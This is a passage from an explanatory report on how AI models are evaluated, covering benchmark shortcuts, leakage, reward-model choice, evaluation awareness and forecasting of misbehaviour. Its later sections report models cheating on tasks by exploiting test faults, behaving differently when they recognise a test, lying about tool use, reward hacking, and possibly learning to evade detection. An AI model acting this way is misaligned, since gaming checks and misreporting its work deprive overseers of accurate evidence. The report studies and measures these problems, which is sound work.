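In the columns for better models, the 30 older models came from the weakest half and the new ones from the top 30%. The method that did best on similar models did worst of the four on these, and both its rankings and its score estimates became less accurate. Its error was still 7.6 points when the older models came from the bottom 70% instead, which put the new models just above their range.

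Predictions suffered much less when the new models came from an unfamiliar developer. When Bowyer and colleagues held out all of one company's models, the average error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.5 points. A developer can therefore reasonably use such a method to follow a training run or compare settings, as Bowyer and colleagues intend, provided that the older models cover the range of scores. The method is poorly suited to finding out whether a new model outscores all earlier ones.

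### Correcting a random sample

The last row of the table uses *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. It starts with the plain average and uses older models only to judge whether the sample happened to be easy or hard. For n random questions out of N,

estimate = score on the sample + (N − n)/N × (average prediction on the untested questions − average prediction on the sample).

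In a simplified example, a test has 1,000 questions, and the new model answers a sample of 50 and gets 36 right, or 72%. The prediction for each question is the share of older models that answered it correctly. These predictions average 50% on the sample and 46% on the other 950 questions, so the sample was 4 points easier for the older models. Those 950 questions are 95% of the test, so the estimate for the full test is 72 + 0.95 × (46 − 50) = 68.2%.

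The older models score more than 20 points lower than the new one, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because only the difference between the two averages matters. Lowering every prediction by 10 points wouldn't change the result. Zhang and colleagues' full version makes better predictions by using a regression to predict the new model's answer to each question from the older models' answers.

The correction helps more when predicted and actual answers are more strongly correlated. It reduces the variance of the estimate by at most the squared correlation divided by (1 + n/N). With a correlation of 0.5 and 50 of 1,000 questions, the variance falls by at most 24% and the typical error by at most about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured an average improvement of 12.6% when the new models were better than the old, and 30.4% when they were similar. With 200 questions, the improvement for better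 models was only 2.3%.

A poor predictor can even add noise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a closely related correction, and in one analysis of deforestation, a deliberately weak predictor raised the number of labels needed to establish a result from 35 to 40. In Bowyer and colleagues' test on better models, the margins of error for the correction and the plain sample overlapped on every measure. The correction is worth using if the older models' answers are already available, but money for collecting them would be better spent on more questions.

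### Predicting whole tests

A firm could skip some tests entirely, rather than shorten each one, and predict their scores from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, predicts a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and two factors that describe how models' strengths differ. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. The predictions ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs at least 5 points apart.

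They also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. With five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error was 3.9 points. This figure is optimistic because they chose the five using the same scores they then predicted, and counted zero error for the benchmarks that were run.

A stricter test used only older models to predict the scores of 27 newly released ones. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians again include the known scores as errors of zero, which matters more here. If a model has 25 scores and 10 are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 prediction errors. Most of the predictions for that model could be off by much more than 2.6 points.

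More useful to a buyer is their study of which predictions to trust. Predictions were more accurate when

- many models had scores on the benchmark, and another benchmark had closely correlated scores;
- the new model already had many scores, and a similar model was in the data;
- the data included models released not long before the new one.

Leaving out all benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference, so a mathematics test isn't necessarily the best predictor of another mathematics test.

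Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined most of these signs with a measure of how much several prediction methods disagree, and trained a small model to estimate the size of each prediction's error. Keeping only the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error reduced the median error to 1.8 points. The median was 2.5 points when they kept the lowest 40% and 3.1 when they kept the lowest 60%. A firm could accept the predictions with the lowest estimates and spend its budget on running the other tests.

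They checked these risk estimates on scores hidden at random, though, not on the newly released models, so someone evaluating an unusually strong model should be more cautious than the estimates suggest. You also can't tell from a predicted score whether a model has seen a test's answers, or where it fails. For these reasons, Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that being able to predict a benchmark's scores doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary.

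### What a robustness suite should look like

Some suites are meant to test whether models rely on misleading cues. Salaudeen and other co-authors argue in a separate 2025 paper that many popular suites can't do this. They say a suite works only if a model that ignores the cue does better on the shifted data than one that uses it. On such a suite, they argue, accuracy before the shift should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy after it. Most popular suites do show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues recommend preferring suites that don't.

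The invented skin cancer classifiers from earlier illustrate the condition. Models 1 to 3 judge lesions equally well, but model 1 ignores the ink marks and model 3 relies on them most, which gave it the top score at the old hospital. Their accuracy at other hospitals depends on how reliably the ink marks indicate cancer there.

| Accuracy of ink in the test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
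| 85% | 80% | 81.5% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 71% | 62% |

In the first row, ink has become less reliable, but it is still more accurate than the models' predictions without it. The models that rely on it most therefore score highest, and the accuracies lie on a rising line. A developer who used this suite to test a method for removing the ink cue would wrongly conclude that the method does harm; only the suite in the last row tests reliance on ink.

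The argument also holds only if the models in the pool differ in how much they use the cue. If they differ only in skill, their scores form a rising line even where the cue fails, so a rising line doesn't prove that a suite is insensitive. Scattered results don't prove that it is sensitive either, because they can also come from having too few independent examples.

There is also the practical objection that a suite in which the cue fails may be unlike any place where the model will be used. Model 3 is the best choice for a clinic where ink is right 85% of the time, and choosing model 1 because of the last row would lower the clinic's score by 3 points. Salaudeen and colleagues are right about suites meant to diagnose reliance on a cue, but a suite used to choose a model for a particular clinic should resemble that clinic, whether or not the results follow a line.

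A dataset from a new source doesn't necessarily test for known shortcuts either. Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined this for question answering, where researchers have documented several shortcuts, such as picking the phrase nearest to words that also occur in the question. They compared how well models did on various OOD datasets with how much the models relied on these shortcuts. Scores on some datasets indicated this reliance much better than scores on others, and some were worse indicators than scores on an ordinary in-distribution test. One reason was that the same shortcuts worked in both the old and the new datasets.

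When the shortcut is known, it is safer to measure a model's reliance on it directly. The tester divides the questions into those where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it gives a wrong one, then compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. A drop from 90% on the first group to 60% on the second suggests that the model relies on the shortcut, unless the second group is harder for some other reason.

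### Keeping, replacing and re-validating tests

A firm can maintain its suite in six steps:

1. Write down the decision each test supports, such as picking the best model, applying a pass mark or detecting a known shortcut. Drop tests that support none.
2. Run each test several times on a few recent models. If the differences between models the firm would realistically choose among are no larger than the differences between runs, add questions or replace the test.
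3. Compare the scores with results on the job whenever the firm has them. Where two tests disagree about a pair of models, try that pair on the job before discarding either test.
4. Shorten a test by taking a random sample of its questions. For a margin of error of 3 points either way at an accuracy of 80%, this takes about 680 questions. Use regression or predicted scores only for models within the range of those already tested.
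5. Run the full test on any model that appears to be better than all earlier ones, and on a few others picked at random. If the estimates are off by more than chance allows, refit the predictor with the new results.
6. Before replacing a test, run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that a change of test doesn't look like a change in the models.

The firm should repeat the second and third steps when most models score near the top of a test, when the harness changes, or when a new kind of model appears. It should use models that were not used to choose the tests, because the winner's curse applies to tests too.

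## Screening with tests that models train on or can recognise

Once people use a test to decide which models to buy or release, developers have a reason to raise their scores on it, and the scores may become a worse guide to the target. A model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have trained it specifically to score well on the test. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

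### Leaked questions

*Test leakage* happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had people write new problems without using language models, and discarded any that a second person solved differently. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems were left.

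Lower scores on new questions point to leakage only if those questions are no harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems, compared with 4.07 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, versus 20% expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned the original questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. With about 1,200 questions in each set and an accuracy near 80%, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so a 2-point drop for one model could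 easily be due to chance.

Like faulty tasks, leaked questions change the ranking only if they affect models unequally, and a leaked test still has some use. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used a check that takes less work, changing the numbers in the original questions. The gap was 6% for Gemma 2 2B, about 1% for GPT-4o and −2% for Phi-3 Mini. This check can miss some leakage, because a model that has memorised how to solve a question may still get it right with other numbers. Leakage can also affect more capable models, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

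Fresh questions can reveal memorised answers but not unequal practice, which is the problem that train-before-test addresses.

### Picking a reward model by its accuracy

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a *reward model* to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds that score highly more common. Developers want the reward model that will produce the best language model after training. To choose one, they usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a preference test, which is how often each one gives the better answer the top score.

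In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether a reward model's accuracy on their preference test predicts results in two uses. The first was *best-of-N* sampling, where a fixed language model writes N answers, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, scores on the preference test had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked. The second was training a language model, for which they used 17 reward models. The last two columns of the table are average scores on other benchmarks.

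| Reward models | Number | Preference test | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the language model | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The mismatched reward models came from a different base model than the language model, or were trained on different prompts. The deliberately bad ones were trained on reversed preferences.

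The language model scored 54.1 before this training. The reward model with the highest test score, 72.9, raised its score only to 54.5, while one with a test score of 55.6 raised it to 60.7. Picking the top scorer therefore gave a regret of 6.2 points. For best-of-N sampling, the top scorer was the best of the 17, so regret was zero.

The correlation between test score and training result, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The test can therefore detect a very bad reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to go with worse training results, because the mismatched models scored well but led to poor results. Training results for the nine matched models differed by only 1.2 points, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

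Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. That seems right, and a developer can also try out a shortlist of two or three candidates. Trying a hundred isn't realistic, because each training run took two days on 16 processors, whereas the preference test takes about eight minutes for a typical small reward model.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

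Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also have opposite effects on the language models trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three preference tests. The language model kept improving when trained with one of them but got much worse when trained with the other, even though the reward kept rising.

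Lai and colleagues think the harm came from the reward model's reasons for its choices. A reward model may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points, and training then produces more bullet points instead of more sympathy. On one test, the harmful reward model gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model. Across their reward models, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter measure, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons are also sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

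Much of that difference comes from the one reward model that did harm. Across the other six, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Two of those six had been trained to do well on the stricter measure, and another AI model wrote the reference reasons and judged the match. The stricter measure is promising because developers need to detect harmful reward models, but the evidence so far that it can detect them comes mostly from one case.

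Scores on other preference tests also correlate weakly with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences and found rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37.

Preference tests mostly use answers written by other models, but in training the reward model scores only answers from the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on these tests may be misleading when the two kinds of answer differ a lot. That model's answers also change as training goes on, so *EvoRS* (2026) argues for checking the reward model on answers produced during training.

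Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified language model that some of a reward model's mistakes do little harm and others help. Wrongly scoring an answer that the language model almost never gives has little effect, at least for a limited amount of training. If the language model often gives a mediocre answer and seldom an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, because it is common and better than average. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad gets the language model past it sooner. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that account for these effects. The new measures usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

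### Pushing a score too far

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens as training increasingly optimises a reward model's score. The score may keep rising while people's true preference for the answers levels off or falls (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), which is called *over-optimisation*. They measured "true" preference with a second reward model that took no part in the training. The gap between the two models' score curves measures the over-optimisation (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

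Heavy-tailed errors can produce curves of this shape. In an invented example, a developer has a language model write n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The answers' quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 999 in every 1,000 answers, the score is the quality plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other one in 1,000 exploits a fault in the reward model and scores 6, though its quality is −2. Across all answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.87.

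| Answers to choose from | Chance that one exploits the fault | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Quality if all errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.1 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 6.0 | −2.0 | 3.4 |

The last column uses the gain formula with the same correlation of 0.87. With 16 answers, the two kinds of error give nearly the same result. With 1,000, the chosen answer's score is at its highest, but the answer is slightly worse than a random one. A preference test of random pairs would probably miss the fault, since only about 0.2% of the pairs would include a faulty answer.

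A correlation measured on ordinary answers doesn't limit how bad the result can be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that behaviour the original model never shows can be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the correlation.

Developers usually measure quality separately during training and stop when it falls. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a case in robot training that this check would miss. The robot's success rate kept rising while one kind of failure also became more common. Developers therefore need to track each kind of failure they care about, as well as the average.

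### Safety scores and general ability

Developers also use test scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability across models. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that the model is more capable, so it is weak evidence that the model is safer.

Some newer results don't fit that pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives results for four successive OpenAI models on prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on eight of the nine, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on eight, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on six. If ability rose with each release, these scores didn't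 consistently rise or fall with it.

The rates in real conversations didn't follow it either. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, six of the nine kinds of content became more common and three became rarer. Hateful answers rose from 11 to 39 per 100,000, while help with non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31 to 11. The users and the instructions given to the models also changed over this period, so the models may not be the only cause. Four models from one company are too few to overturn a finding about many benchmarks, but they show that a release decision needs evidence on each kind of misbehaviour.

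### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of reasoning that showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

A rise like that can improve a safety score even if behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 0.794 × 10 = 7.9%. The measured rate would therefore fall by about a fifth during training with no change for users.

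OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each test.

Williams and colleagues measured how common this is by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use, and by searching its reasoning for signs of awareness. They call reasoning about how the model's work will be checked *metagaming*.

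| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The classification column shows only that a model can tell tests from real use when asked. The model seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The other columns are better evidence that the model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, but they miss any awareness that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

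### Counting a model's cheating

In June, METR (2026) estimated the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, the same measure it used in its study of maintainers' reviews. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts where it detected cheating, meaning that the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness.

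| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The remaining attempts are not a random sample, which is a form of the selective labels problem described earlier.

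The rule for counting cheating also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success gives an estimate more than 20 times as long.

A buyer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure and also look at the cheating rate. For someone checking whether a model could do something dangerous, counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task properly. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model it evaluated was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions,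 but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR might be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous unless there is separate evidence that detection still works.

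### Forecasting behaviour in ordinary use

A developer can avoid many signs of a test by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their method *deployment simulation*:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
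3. Use another AI model to grade the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, before looking at what the model had done in use. The table gives some of the accurate and inaccurate forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

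| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

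OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation did well, with 12 of the same 13 correct, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts couldn't predict any change because every model had a perfect score on them. Without those cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. The developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

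Of the methods compared with simulation, the hardest to beat was assuming that rates of misbehaviour would not change. Simulation gave closer estimates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer should therefore use simulation mainly to look for large changes and should not expect it to improve every estimate.

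Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

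Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The software is harder to copy when a model uses tools that read or change files and websites. In a separate experiment on coding work, another AI model imitated the tools, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. A model that tried to tell these simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

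The same AI grader judged the answers before and after release, so a forecast can look accurate even if the grader misses the same misbehaviour both times. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where misbehaviour rates may differ.

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations. Using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from WildChat still identified which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time.

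### Forecasting rare failures

Simulation is poorly suited to finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still recommends ordinary safety tests for rare but severe risks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures from a small test, even if no failures occur in it. A model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has some probability, however small, of producing the bad behaviour. The researchers estimate this probability for every request in the test and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

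A probability can be written as 10⁻ᵏ, so 0.001 has k = 3. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the k of the most dangerous request by the same factor. For example, the test results might suggest a factor of 0.75.

| Number of requests | k | Probability for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 3 | 0.1% |
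| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts. The researchers estimate the factor by fitting a line to the ten highest results, after a transformation that makes the assumed relation linear.

The main tests of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. For the probability of the single most dangerous request, over tests of various sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error for that probability was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

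A factor of ten is a wide margin for most decisions, but it may be enough to tell a developer whether to expect a failure every day or every few years. The forecasts also assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. In the experiments, an AI model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real users change their requests when one doesn't work, and a new feature can lead to kinds of requests that the test didn't include. A developer can update the test with recent requests, but those requests can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.
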